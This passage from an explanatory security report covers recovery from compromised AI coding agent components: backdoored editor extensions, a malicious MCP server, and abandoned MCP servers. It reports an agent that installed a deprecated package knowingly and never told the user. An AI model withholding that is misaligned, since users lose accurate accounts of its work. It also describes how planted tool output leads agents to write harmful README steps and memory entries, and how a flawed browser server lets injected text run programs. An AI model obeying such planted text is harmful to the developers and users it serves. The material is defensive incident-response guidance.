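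Heaton argues that an update delay would have worked better than a list of approved extensions. He is right about the list, since the Claude Code extension would have been on it. Whether a delay would have worked depends on when it starts. The attacker apparently replaced stored copies of existing versions, so an editor that counts from a version's publication date could accept a file that was only minutes old. The delay has to start when the exact file, identified by its hash, first appears.

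### Recovery steps

Suppose Karim learns at noon on Thursday that version 1.9.0 of the example team's database server is malicious. He installed it on Monday. The server's container can reach only the test database, so the server couldn't send anything out itself. But its outputs went into developers' sessions that could edit code and use the internet.

| Step | What the team does | How it checks the result |
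|---|---|---|
| Stop it loading | Returns to the last signed release, which has version 1.8.0, and closes all open sessions | Compares the hash of every running copy with the approved one |
| Find the affected runs | Searches the inventory and logs for sessions that used 1.9.0 | Compares the list with the server's start times on each machine |
| Replace credentials | Revokes everything the server or those sessions could use | Tries each old credential and confirms that it fails |
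| Restore settings | Copies them from the signed release | Compares their hashes |
| Remove what it wrote | Reviews instruction files, memory and shared documents | Runs ordinary tasks in new sessions and watches what the agent does |
| Check the agents' work | Reviews code, comments and packages from the affected sessions | Rebuilds any release that included the work |
| Notify users | Says which versions and hours matter and what to do | Follows up with those who haven't replied |

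Closing the open sessions is easy to forget, but a session that started before noon still has the malicious server's outputs in its context, even after Karim has replaced the program. The team should also keep an isolated copy of the bad package and the logs before it deletes anything, because it may need to find out later what the package did.

The search for affected runs may need repeating. Cursor's notice first named only extension version 2.1.313. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the notice also covers version 2.1.312, and that the altered files were the Windows and macOS builds. A company that searched its machines only on the first day could have missed version 2.1.312.

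Cursor's quick test has a similar weakness. It looks for the attacker's login key and reports the machine as unaffected if the key is missing. But the malicious code may have failed halfway, or somebody may have removed only the key. The same notice recommends searching installation records, which is a better test. Anyone who installed an altered version should investigate further, whatever the quick test shows.

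The team should replace credentials from a clean machine, as Cursor advises, because a compromised one may expose the new credentials too. It has to replace every credential the affected sessions could use, including those the database server never held, such as the developers' tracker logins. It should also spend a few minutes checking that the old credentials no longer work, since Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. If a clean machine isn't ready, the team can revoke the old credentials immediately and issue new ones later. The developers will be unable to work in the meantime, but that is better than leaving a stolen credential active.

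Cursor supplied clean-up scripts that give an error if any of the files or programs they target remain, but the scripts can't find anything that nobody has reported. If the attacker could have logged in, the owner should rebuild the machine, because the attacker could have added anything. If the login clearly failed, the scripts and new credentials are probably enough.

In the invented case, two changes from affected sessions went into Tuesday's nightly build. Jonas withdraws that build, and Lena writes to the sports clubs that installed it. Her message should separate what the team knows from what it is still checking. Cursor set a good example by sending the team administrator of each customer whose credentials were exposed a list of the exact keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. Revocation protects customers who don't read the e-mail, though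 it may interrupt their systems without warning.

### Text that stays behind

The altered Claude Code extension installed separate scripts that kept running after the user had removed it. A malicious component can also leave text behind by leading an agent to change an instruction file, save a false fact to memory or write a misleading comment in the issue tracker. Other agents will load that text later, when no malicious program is left for a scanner to find. Cursor lists no such changes by the altered extension, but a clean-up has to allow for them.

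Suppose the bad database server returns text on Tuesday that makes Lena's agent add a harmful setup step to a README. On Wednesday, Jonas's agent reads the README and proposes saving the step to memory. The step looks like an ordinary project note, so Jonas approves it. On Thursday the team removes the server and restores the README, but the memory entry remains. A search for sessions that used version 1.9.0 would miss Jonas's session, because he never opened the database.

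The search therefore has to follow the text:

1. List all sessions that used the bad component.
2. List everything those sessions wrote, including files, memory entries, comments and messages to other agents.
3. Add every session that later read any of it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for the added sessions, until there are no new ones.

The team might start with nine sessions, find four more that read their work, then one more, and then none, leaving 14 to review. This method flags too many sessions, since most of them probably did nothing wrong. It also depends on records of what each session read and wrote.

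If an affected session changed the shared instruction file, the search will soon include almost every session. It would then be quicker to restore all files and memory to their state before Monday's installation, and add back only work that a person has reviewed. The team would lose some useful notes, and the review would take perhaps a day or two. That seems reasonable for three days' work, but much less so if the component had been there for six months.

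Agents can help with the search, but the team should use new sessions with no saved memory. An agent that loads the planted text during the search may follow it. The team should keep the affected transcripts in the evidence store and mark them so that nobody can resume them. Deleting them would destroy the record of how the text spread.

### Reaching people who already have a bad component

Removing a component from a registry protects people who haven't installed it yet. What happens to everyone else depends on who holds the copy.

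| Source | How the operator withdraws it | What users still have | How they may find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill registry | Removes the listing or the repository | The copied folder, which agents keep loading | News reports, or a warning if the registry knows who they are |
| Package registry | Removes or deprecates the version | Installed copies and anything they changed | A warning at the next installation, or a security advisory |
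| Editor marketplace | Removes the version and offers a clean one | Leftover scripts, settings and text | Messages in the editor, and e-mail |
| Remote service | Repairs the server or shuts it down | Earlier outputs in transcripts and memory | Direct contact, if the service has user accounts |

When Vercel and Microsoft removed the Paperclip copies, the skills stayed on the machines of people who had installed them. Removing a package from npm also doesn't undo changes it has already made, such as the rogue MCP server that SANDWORM_MODE added to agents' settings.

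Automatic updates make withdrawal faster, because they can replace a bad version without anyone reading a notice. But they also distributed the altered Claude Code extension. A registry could publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes for agents to check whenever they load a component. Users could then delay ordinary updates without delaying a withdrawal. The list's operator would need to correct mistakes quickly, since one false entry could stop thousands of agents from working.

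A remote service can withdraw a bad tool from all its users at once, but they may not be able to verify the repair. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined 18,770 servers in the official MCP Registry and found that 3,007 of them (16.0%) offered a remote connection but listed neither a package nor a source repository, so their users have no code to inspect after a repair.

Some operators may also have no way to reach their users. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it tested lacked OAuth, the usual login system for such services. Some may identify users in another way, but an operator without user accounts can't contact the people affected. The study also found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements about 72 hours apart. A user whose server vanishes can't easily tell whether the operator withdrew it for safety, moved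 it or abandoned it.

### Abandoned MCP servers

Many components become unsafe without being attacked, because their maintainers stop fixing them. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research into deprecated servers by Glow Labs, part of a security company. A server is deprecated when its maintainers have advised people to stop using it. The researchers read transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, an agent that was asked to set up a GitHub server chose an archived one from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own.

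In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appeared to have taken the old package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for that package. These figures don't show how often agents choose abandoned servers, because the researchers looked only at sessions where an agent had installed or suggested one. They found the pattern in several products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

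npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, and five of the packages are among its 100 most popular for MCP. Even allowing for automated and repeat downloads, these are plainly not forgotten programs that nobody runs.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Planted text can make the agent use the server to run other programs, even if the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers closed the report because they had archived the server in May 2025. None of the four flaws will be fixed in that repository. Zorz reports that nobody has seen an attacker use them yet.

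The maintainers said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated. Deprecation would produce a warning, but the package would still install. In one session, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, points out that the makers of agent programs could refuse deprecated servers, but every maker would have to. He considers it too expensive to update the models' knowledge. He may be too pessimistic, since companies release new models regularly, but old tutorials will remain in the training data, and the old names may too. Cohen says only the package owners can protect people who keep using these servers, by fixing the flaws.

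Besides warning users, a registry such as npm could stop an automated installation of a deprecated package until a person confirms it, and name a maintained replacement. Doing this for every deprecated package would break many harmless builds, so it would be better to start with packages that have serious unfixed flaws. But the flaws Glow Labs found have no CVE numbers, so the registry would first need some other way to learn about them. Ordinary dependency scanners miss these servers too, because agents often start them directly without adding them to the project's list of packages.

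The invented team's approved list would block a server that is already abandoned, but not one that its maintainers abandon after approval. Ruth therefore checks once a month whether each server on the list still has a maintainer. If one doesn't, the team moves to a maintained replacement while the old server still works, so that they don't have to find one in a hurry after an attack.
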